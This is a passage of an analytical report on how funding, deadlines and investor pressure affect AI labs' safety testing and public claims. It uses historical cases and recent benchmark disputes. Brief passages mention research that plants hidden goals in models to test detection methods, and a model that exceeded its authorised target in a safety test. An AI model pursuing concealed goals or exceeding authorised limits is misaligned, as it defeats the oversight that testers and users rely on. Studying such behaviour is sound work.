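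NASA's own safety office understated the danger. It estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again, partly because it left three known losses out of its calculation. Investigators later estimated that foam came off that area on about one flight in ten.

The schedule was not the only cause. Foam had come off the tanks since the early flights, and each safe landing made it look more like a maintenance problem. In 1992, long before Node 2 had a launch date, NASA first launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still unresolved. The investigators therefore said only that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision in October. They had also heard some senior managers deny that there was undue pressure, while staff in both the shuttle and station programmes described it. They found that the evidence favoured the staff. Even so, one disaster can't show how often NASA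 kept to a tight schedule without harm.

### Earnings targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at about 400 American companies and interviewed 20 others. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% of executives at public companies agreed that their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. More than half agreed that it would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions.

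AI labs resemble some of the companies in the survey more than others:

| Type of company | Would cut discretionary spending | Would delay a new project |
|---|---|---|
| All public companies | 79.9% | 55.3% |
| Public technology companies | 90.0% | 71.8% |
| Unprofitable public companies | 82.9% | 70.7% |
| Private companies | 86.4% | 59.1% |

The survey covered only 46 private companies, so the difference between them and public companies could be due to chance. But the survey provides no evidence that private ownership protects long-term spending.

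In a second question, Graham and colleagues described a project that would return 16% to a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, the executives put the chance of accepting it at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' earnings forecast, 59% if the project would make the company miss by ten cents a share, and 52% if the company was going to miss by a wide margin anyway. A wish to hit the target can't explain the 52% figure, because the target was already out of reach. Some executives seem reluctant to lower reported earnings at any time.

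The executives' reasons fit Stein's model of inflated earnings. If investors believe that a healthy company can always find another cent or two of earnings per share, even a small miss suggests hidden trouble. In the survey, 60% of executives at public companies agreed that outsiders would suspect unknown problems after a miss.

One finance chief explained that companies would rather change their spending than their accounts because auditors can question an accounting choice but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. The survey took place mostly in late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so executives had unusually strong reasons to leave the accounts alone, or at least to say they did. Still, tighter financial oversight could push managers towards cuts that no auditor would examine, such as shortening a safety test.

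The survey measures what executives say they might do, and Graham and colleagues got replies from only 8.4% of the people they emailed. The researchers suspect the true figures are higher, because few people like to admit they would damage their own company. The wording is a bigger limitation for the question of safety, because an executive who agreed to cut "discretionary spending" may have been thinking of advertising, and the researchers didn't ask about safety work separately.

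### Which findings carry over to AI labs

Deadlines probably affect AI labs in the same direction as drug regulators, because a launch is as visible as a drug approval. Labs may be even more vulnerable, because many of the people who test an AI model own shares in the company that sells it, whereas drug reviewers have no share in a drug's sales. A drug also typically reaches the regulator after five to ten years of human trials, so haste at the end affects only the review of that evidence. AI labs mostly test their own products, and a rushed schedule can leave them with less evidence to review.

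The 20% figure can't be applied to AI, because it depends on how regulators collect reports about drugs, and AI has no comparable record of the harm each model causes. Labs also release far fewer models than regulators approve drugs. The main US estimate for December drew on 7,189 drug-disease pairings and was still uncertain, so an effect of the same size would be almost impossible to detect among a few dozen major AI releases. The lack of such statistics for AI labs is therefore little reason to think that they don't rush.

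NASA's experience is most relevant to labs that have promised to resolve certain safety findings before a release. A manager in a hurry can get around such a promise without breaking it by moving a finding into a milder category. Anyone investigating a lab would learn more from a classification that changed shortly before a launch than from whether the launch was on time. The Node 2 date is also a warning about staged financing, because a milestone that is reasonable when a lab signs the contract can become dangerous once the work falls behind. Unlike NASA, which couldn't replace Congress as its funder, a lab with a good reputation may be able to find another investor.

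Earnings targets probably put more pressure on a lab's launch dates than on its testing budget. Suppose a lab has quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about what Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2026, and spends $25 million of it on safety tests. Cancelling every test would save only 0.15% of revenue, which investors would hardly notice. Launching a new model a month early might bring in $500 million of extra sales, 20 times the saving from cancelling the tests. The spending figures are invented, but the gap would still be wide if testing cost several times more. Anthropic's IPO made quarterly results more prominent, but a private lab that has promised its investors rapid sales growth has the same reason to launch early.

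## Do governments and charities press researchers in the same way?

Government agencies paid for research on machine translation, robots and reasoning programs long before investors put billions into AI labs. The agencies didn't stand to profit, but they too wanted results, often by a deadline. They also had more power than any single investor has over today's largest labs, because they could cut off most of a field's funding in an entire country.

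### Machine translation in the United States

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating simple Russian sentences into readable English, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded machine translation for about a decade. In 1964 they paid for an expert committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the work. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the goal had been English indistinguishable from an American scientist's own writing.

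ALPAC saw two ways to justify the spending. An agency could support good science broadly relevant to its mission, or development that would soon save money or meet a practical need. ALPAC decided that the agencies had spent most of the money for practical reasons, so it asked whether they had got a useful translation service.

They hadn't. After eight years, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the computer's output, which made the process slightly slower than ordinary translation and more expensive. A 1965 study tested people who read Russian scientific papers in the Air Force's machine translations, and compared them with readers of human translations:

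| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

There was also no translator shortage for machines to relieve. The government employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

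ALPAC's verdict ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*. By the year after the verdict, only a few US institutions still had projects, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. But the committee didn't cause the whole decline. Hutchins notes that projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before it reported, and that Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. He also notes that a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

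Hutchins agrees with much of ALPAC's verdict. The translations were poor and didn't appear to justify their cost, even if the agencies had spent $12 million to $13 million on American research rather than the $20 million ALPAC quoted. But ALPAC considered only the US government's need to read Russian, not what businesses might want from translation. It also compared the 1954 sentences with recent translations of a real scientific article, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Georgetown and IBM had built the 1954 system to handle just those sentences, so the comparison made the later research look worse than it was.

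ALPAC wanted the science to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, after other scientists worried that agencies would use the report to justify cutting that research too. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody yet had. He was right, but his forecast was little use to an agency that wanted savings soon. The agencies had good reason to stop paying for a translation service that didn't work, but much less reason to leave the field with so little money for two decades. Hutchins writes that research continued to progress in Europe and Japan in the meantime.

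### Artificial intelligence in Britain

Britain's Science Research Council, then the main funder of university science, commissioned a review of AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Applications for AI grants were rising, and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer. The council seems to have been concerned about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill had no background in AI and spent 39 working days on the review.

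The council published his survey, along with several replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about work between the two, which he called "Building Robots". This included programs that played games or moved coloured blocks around a table-top. They imitated human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining how the brain works.

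Lighthill judged that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers once promised, though scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. His main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses between ten moves at each step has 100,000 possible sequences to consider after five steps, and 10 billion after ten. Methods that worked on small problems could therefore fail on larger ones, even with a much faster computer.

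An introduction added later to the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the council. Research continued, but Britain didn't attempt another major programme until after a review meeting in September 1982.

Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from his papers that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so it is hard to say how much the steer changed his conclusions. A funder can influence a review by choosing the reviewer and framing the question, even if it never edits the report.

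John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, objected that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific purpose. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes this purpose as the study of how any system, human or machine, can represent information and solve problems. Lighthill judged such work only by what it contributed to industry or biology, so good science could fail his test.

But McCarthy also thought AI researchers had earned some of the criticism. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. Others had invented a general method and wrongly predicted what computers would achieve with it by certain dates. Such claims may attract money for a while, but a disappointed funder can later point to the ones that failed.

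The council's advisers later supported more spending. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Agar notes that in October 1982 Needham co-wrote a review of British AI that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Computers and AI methods had both changed by then, so the review doesn't prove that he was wrong in 1973. But it suggests that a judgement about weak work in one decade shouldn't determine a field's funding in the next.

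### DARPA's military demonstrations

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to develop better chips, software and machine intelligence, and let uses emerge from them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress wouldn't pay for that. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Cooper built the proposal around three military systems instead. It quotes Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) on Cooper's view that each goal needed a target date and milestones to show that the work was on time.

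The plan won DARPA a larger computing budget. It became a ten-year, billion-dollar programme with something to appeal to each military service, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. The Air Force would get a computerised assistant for pilots, the Navy software for managing battles, and the Army self-driving vehicles.

The contractor Martin Marietta built the first self-driving truck, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, in nine months. According to Lockheed Martin, the contractor's successor, six racks of computers steered the truck along a road using images from a roof camera. This was impressive for the 1980s, but driving along a road is much simpler than the missions DARPA had described to Congress, such as scouting across a minefield.

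Public demonstrations can take time away from research. A team that must show officials a moving vehicle on a certain day has a reason to choose an easy road and software it already trusts, even if it would learn more from a harder route. Leighty and Lane describe a partnership that could reduce this conflict, in which DARPA concentrated on the technology for autonomous navigation and an Army programme put on demonstrations for future users. It is unclear from the contractor's account whether preparing the truck held back any research.

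The Pilot's Associate was meant to help a pilot plan a mission and deal with faults. In a March 1988 demonstration, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, revised a mission plan and advised on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, six times too slow for a real flight. Nobody considered the project late, because DARPA expected much faster computers by about 1990. The demonstration was a more sensible milestone than NASA's fixed date for the Node 2 launch, because it tested only what the team could reasonably have achieved by then.

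The Air Force then asked for a system it could put into aircraft within three years, but the project never got that far, and its failure seems to have been clear by around 1991. Some of the research behind it succeeded. By 1987, for example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that could recognise 1,000 spoken words in real time with over 90% accuracy. The Good Science Project explains that the managers of such research didn't answer to the managers of the military applications, so the Pilot's Associate team couldn't redirect the research to suit its own needs. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in the 2000s with a series of contests called the Grand Challenges, which led to the first self-driving cars.

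DARPA's demands also changed with the politics of the time. In the 1960s, its computing office could justify a project by the project's value to the country. In the 1980s, Washington expected most of DARPA's spending to have clear, near-term military value. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, DARPA would fund many projects only if one of the armed services set aside part of its own budget to continue them. A researcher could therefore lose funding when the director changed, even if the work was just as good.

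### How this differs from pressure by investors

An investor can profit from a rare success, but an official usually can't. Suppose 20 projects cost $10 million each, 19 of them fail, and one produces something worth $500 million. A fund that owned all of them would turn $200 million into $500 million. An official who had funded them would have to explain 19 failures to the legislature, while the benefits of the success went to companies and the public. The official therefore has good reason to prefer 20 modest projects that each have something to show at the end of the year. Impatient investors can push a lab towards bigger risks, as earlier sections explained, but impatient officials are more likely to push researchers towards demonstrations that are unlikely to fail.

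That caution may make research less ambitious, but it also removes one reason to hurry. An agency doesn't need to sell its stake before a bad result becomes public, and it can fund work that will never make a profit. It can even wait decades if the politicians who oversee it let it.

Researchers may find a government harder to replace than an investor. British university researchers had few other funders to turn to after the Science Research Council lost confidence in their field. Having several funders doesn't help much if they all take the same advice. Three government funders supported American machine translation, but they relied on one committee for advice. When the Texas project restarted in 1978, it was funded by Siemens, a German company that had its own reasons to want translation.

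### What this means for AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they don't. Much of it produces nothing to sell, so researchers outside the large AI companies need money from charities, governments or the companies themselves. A charity has much the same power as a government research council. It can end a project by declining to renew a grant, and if it pays for most of the work on a particular problem, it can end that work too.

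Short grants push researchers toward questions they can answer quickly. Suppose a charity gives a two-year grant to study whether AI models conceal their goals, and wants a finished paper with the renewal application in month 18. If hiring the team takes three months, the researchers have 15 months to find something worth publishing. They would be unwise to choose a question that might take three years, even if everybody involved thought it more important. If the charity gave a longer grant and tolerated early failures, it would remove much of this pressure.

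The charity will also want a way to measure progress. The team could plant hidden goals in 20 small models, test its method on them, and report that it found 18. This experiment is useful because the researchers know the right answers, but a 90% success rate on planted goals may be a poor guide to how well the method finds goals that arise by accident in a much larger model. The result could mislead donors as the 1954 translations did, with worse consequences if a lab relied on the method to decide whether a model was safe to release. Pierce warned in ALPAC that small experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive, and wanted each research centre to have enough money to work on a realistic scale.

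A charity should still try to measure the results of the research it funds. ALPAC found that the government had no reliable way to judge the quality of the translations it paid for, and it listed better evaluation methods first among the research to support. Without such methods, a charity has to rely on reputation or whoever makes the boldest promises. The charity could ask a team to explain why its method works and to publish the cases where it fails. This would also address McCarthy's complaint about AI papers that announce a success without explaining the mechanism.

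An AI lab that funds research can refuse to renew a grant, as other funders can, but it also has a financial interest in the product. Suppose it pays an outside team to test whether its model gives dangerous advice, but not whether the model can deceive its testers. The team can do honest work, publish everything it finds and still leave the more worrying question unanswered. As with Lighthill's review, it makes sense to look for the funder's influence in the choice of question and researcher, which the published results may not reveal.

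## Does the need for funding lead labs to claim too much?

A lab that needs money has to convince people who mostly can't check its technology themselves. The agencies that paid for machine translation after the 1954 demonstration were in that position, and so are many investors today. A company may lie to funders about what it has built, or publish accurate results but leave out unfavorable ones. Its staff may also announce a result they sincerely believe before anyone has checked it. A link to funding is much easier to prove for a lie told to investors than for a hasty post on social media.

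### Fraud on investors

Lawyers call it "AI washing" when companies overstate their use of AI to attract investors, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024). One such case concerns the US shopping app Nate, whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases on shopping websites, except in a few "edge cases". These claims helped Nate raise more than $40 million, according to Payment Expert's *FBI alleges Nate deceived investors with Philippines workers posing as AI* (2025).

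The US Department of Justice alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors say he also told employees to keep the automation rate secret. He may have hoped to make the claim true before anyone found out, but investors were paying for a product they thought already worked.

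Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed parallel cases against Saniger on 9 April 2025 (Leiva, 2025). The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that Nate relied on human labour (Fortune, 2025). An indictment isn't a finding of guilt, but if the allegations are true, the link to funding is direct, because the false statements were part of the pitch to investors.

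The link is weaker in the case of Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, because the SEC's complaint was about what it told current and prospective clients of its advisory business, not people investing in Delphia itself. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia claimed in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for “AI washing”*. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia and another adviser, Global Predictions, weren't using AI as they said. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, the trade magazine Financial Advisor reported.

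Neither company was training advanced AI models, so these cases are weak evidence about how often large labs exaggerate. The claims were also unusually easy to disprove, since an investigator could compare them with the companies' records. A large lab can make a strong impression by choosing which accurate numbers to report, and regulators would struggle to call that fraud.

### How private testing raises a published score

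Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. Labs advertise high ratings because customers and investors can understand them at a glance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

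Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Every rating contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose all the versions deserve the same rating, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). A lab that publishes only the highest score will, on average, overstate the true rating by this much:

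| Versions tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes against an equally good model. This advantage is small, but it can change the order of models with nearly equal ratings. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the effect of luck. The site could also remove the overstatement by rating the chosen version again using only new votes.

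Some versions of a model really are better than others, and a lab does nothing wrong by testing several and releasing the best. But Meta took second place on LMArena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that was different from the one the public could download. More votes on the experimental version couldn't have shown how the released one would rank. When LMArena later added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had called its entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

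Companies can also learn from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In one experiment, training on a limited amount of such data improved performance on ArenaHard, a set of test questions similar to those on the site, by up to 112%, which would take a score of 20 to about 42. This doesn't mean that a model's public rating would rise by the same proportion, or that the model would get better at anything else.

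LMArena disputed the criticism, saying that it invited every company to submit more models for testing and that it wasn't unfair if one chose to submit more than another. This answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical problem, because if every company published only its best score, all the scores would be too high.

The need for funding doesn't explain Meta's behaviour well. Meta pays for its AI research largely from advertising profits, so it didn't need a high rating to raise money. It may have wanted to reassure shareholders about its spending on AI, but that is an inference, and competition with other labs would explain the entry equally well.

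### Who paid for the FrontierMath test

A lab can also pay for the test it later uses to advertise its model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

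OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set of problems to check the results.

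In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model for its December announcement, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. But a customer who expected the released model to match the announcement would have been disappointed.

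OpenAI funded the test, so the case mainly shows how a lab can influence what the public knows about a test by paying for it. Any connection with OpenAI's own need for capital is an inference. A striking score would have helped the company raise money, but it would also have helped it recruit staff and attract customers.

### Two scores for one model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, saying in the opening of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the model has to explore each one, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, also published a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

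The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and controls what information it retains between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The 99.9% score used a "Provider Adapter" for OpenAI's models that preserves the state of their reasoning, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

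OpenAI had complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness before. In July, its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% with that harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. That beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

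The complaint was largely valid, even though it came from the losing side. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings were fair if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the test, but he ruled out software built to solve the benchmark. He was willing to accept that different settings could make models harder to compare, as long as companies clearly reported the settings and the cost.

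Both Astra scores are accurate, but the 62.7% is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer with the same features could achieve. A headline that gives only the higher number encourages people to compare it with rivals' scores on the standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five of its metrics after the launch, so some early comparisons soon went out of date.

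Even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra could do everything a person can. ASCII.jp reports that ARC Prize itself calls the test a limited one, set in closed environments, and says that saturating it doesn't prove artificial general intelligence.

Outsiders could make sense of the two scores because ARC Prize published both and explained the settings. They have less information when a lab also designs the test. OpenAI's announcement also says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new safety test, while Astra never did. OpenAI specifies in the same sentence that GPT-5.6 Sol ran "without production safeguards", but doesn't say whether Astra did too. If Astra had safeguards, they could explain as much of the difference as the model does.

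OpenAI was about to seek the money it raised in November, so a link between the headline score and funding is plausible. But this link is inferred from timing, and OpenAI also had a new product to sell.

### Announcements before the checks

Google announced Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known.

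Alphabet had made about $60 billion in profit the year before, so it wasn't short of money. Competition more likely caused the haste, since Microsoft was about to add OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. The shares may have fallen partly because investors feared Google was losing ground, and not only because of one wrong answer about astronomy. The episode still shows that an announcement meant to reassure shareholders can have the opposite effect.

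OpenAI staff made a more basic mistake in October 2025. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in already published papers. He had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of a solution himself. Weil deleted the post.

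Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it's a different achievement from the one Weil claimed, and one message to Bloom would have cleared up the confusion. No documented evidence links the claim to funding. OpenAI's valuation always depends on people believing in its models, so that doesn't explain why Weil posted this claim before checking it.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic made its most disputed scientific claim closer in time to a share sale. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, the company said Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

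Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and sent a report to the human scientists.

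Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present the evidence in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Transcripts of the session show Claude examining the DNA sequences directly and recognising that the repeats were odd. Each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and the repeats are highly active when one of the viruses that carry them infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

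The researchers hadn't worked out what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Dario Amodei nevertheless wrote that Anthropic suspected it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's press release.

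A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described essentially the same finding. His group had studied the system for four years and had shared its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private account.

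Mestre offered two explanations. Information from his work might have reached Claude through its training, or Anthropic's scientists might have guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thought the second more plausible, and said he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken anything. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and there is no established evidence that it used his work, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have spotted the pattern beside it.

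If Mestre is right that the findings match, his work makes the pattern more likely to be real but weakens Anthropic's claim to have found it first. The dispute over Claude's autonomy is harder to settle. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Choosing a promising family of enzymes takes expertise, even if the prompt is short. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw "a real shift", because Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting. One useful check would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts.

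The link to funding is partly documented. Anthropic told prospective investors about the discovery in its S-1, published 33 days after the announcement. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic writes that the "molecular machine" might become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Anthropic describes itself there as making discoveries "with Claude", a more modest claim than that Claude made them autonomously. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on careful wording.

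It is only an inference that Anthropic announced the result early because of the IPO. The company was also introducing a new research group and competing with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which all have similar scientific tools. It may also have wanted good news while the public was worried about AI agents escaping control.

### Doubted claims that held up

Exaggerated claims are more newsworthy when they prove false than when they turn out to be roughly right, so a list of famous cases will make labs look less reliable than they are. Some doubts about AI and mathematics now look mistaken. In January 2026, three months after Weil deleted his post, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved one of Erdős's problems more or less autonomously, and that he knew of no earlier published solution. Astra then scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to ASCII.jp,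 less than two years after sceptics had questioned o3's score of 25% on the benchmark.

Neither result makes the earlier announcements accurate. GPT-5 hadn't solved the ten problems in October 2025, and the released o3 scored about 10%. An investor who believed the claims might have made a good profit anyway, because the technology improved so quickly. This weakens one of the usual penalties for exaggeration, since investors have little reason to complain if a lab's next model can do what the lab wrongly said the last one could.

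## Have labs cut testing and safety staff to launch sooner?

If a company skips a safety test, its customers may discover problems the test would have caught. OpenAI's testers have complained more than once of having too little time, and the company has broken up or merged several safety teams since 2024. Accounts of these cases mention launch dates and competitors, but they don't trace the hurry to an investor's demand.

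### Why testing takes time

Testers need to find out what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get the most out of it. This work, which they call elicitation, includes giving the model tools, rewriting their instructions and sometimes training it further on a task. An ability that doesn't appear on the first day may appear after two weeks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results determine which safeguards a model needs. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If testers run out of time and underestimate a model's capabilities, OpenAI may release it with safeguards meant for a weaker model.

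Computers can speed up part of safety testing. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and software can run that many in a day. But then people have to read the results and decide how serious they are. Engineers have to change the model, and testers have to repeat their work in case the change caused a new problem. They also have to repeat it if the lab kept training the model in the meantime. Outside experts need access to the final version too, or they may be examining a model that nobody will use.

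In a hypothetical schedule, the tests take two days, interpreting the results takes three, fixing a problem takes seven, and repeating the tests takes two. A lab that allows one week would find the problem but wouldn't have time to fix it. Even if automation made the tests instantaneous, the process would only shrink from fourteen days to ten.

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The group therefore can't delay a launch on its own.

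### Launch dates set before the results

Some companies have defended testing products on the public. In February 2023, the month Microsoft introduced its Bing chatbot, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that nobody could build the perfect product in a lab. "You have to get it out and test it with people," he said, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

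Mehdi had a point, because millions of users will try things that no testing team would think of. But public testing only works for harm that a company can notice and fix. The harms in OpenAI's framework are immediate or irreversible, so public testing would reveal them too late. His remark also doesn't show that Microsoft shortened any particular test.

In summer 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Three people told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date. The team had just one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and one of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

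OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. This doesn't prove that the company would have ignored a bad result, but it may have made a delay harder to propose.

An OpenAI spokesman said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners, Windows Central reported. Both accounts could be accurate, because the team may have completed every test on its list without having time to investigate odd results. The White House responded that President Biden expected companies to keep their voluntary commitments on testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, but ensuring compliance was still up to the companies.

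Nearly a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had generally cut testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models.

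GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison, because it was a big step up from earlier models and a small update needs less testing. A lab that releases more often can also spend less time on each model without testing less overall. But OpenAI would have had to test 26 models for a week each to match the six months it spent on GPT-4. The reports attribute the haste to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion at the time, and its valuation depended partly on staying ahead of these competitors, but that links the haste to its investors only indirectly.

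When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had updated four days after the report came out. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it. Investors and customers had little chance of noticing a missed test if employees couldn't tell.

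### Computing power and safety staff

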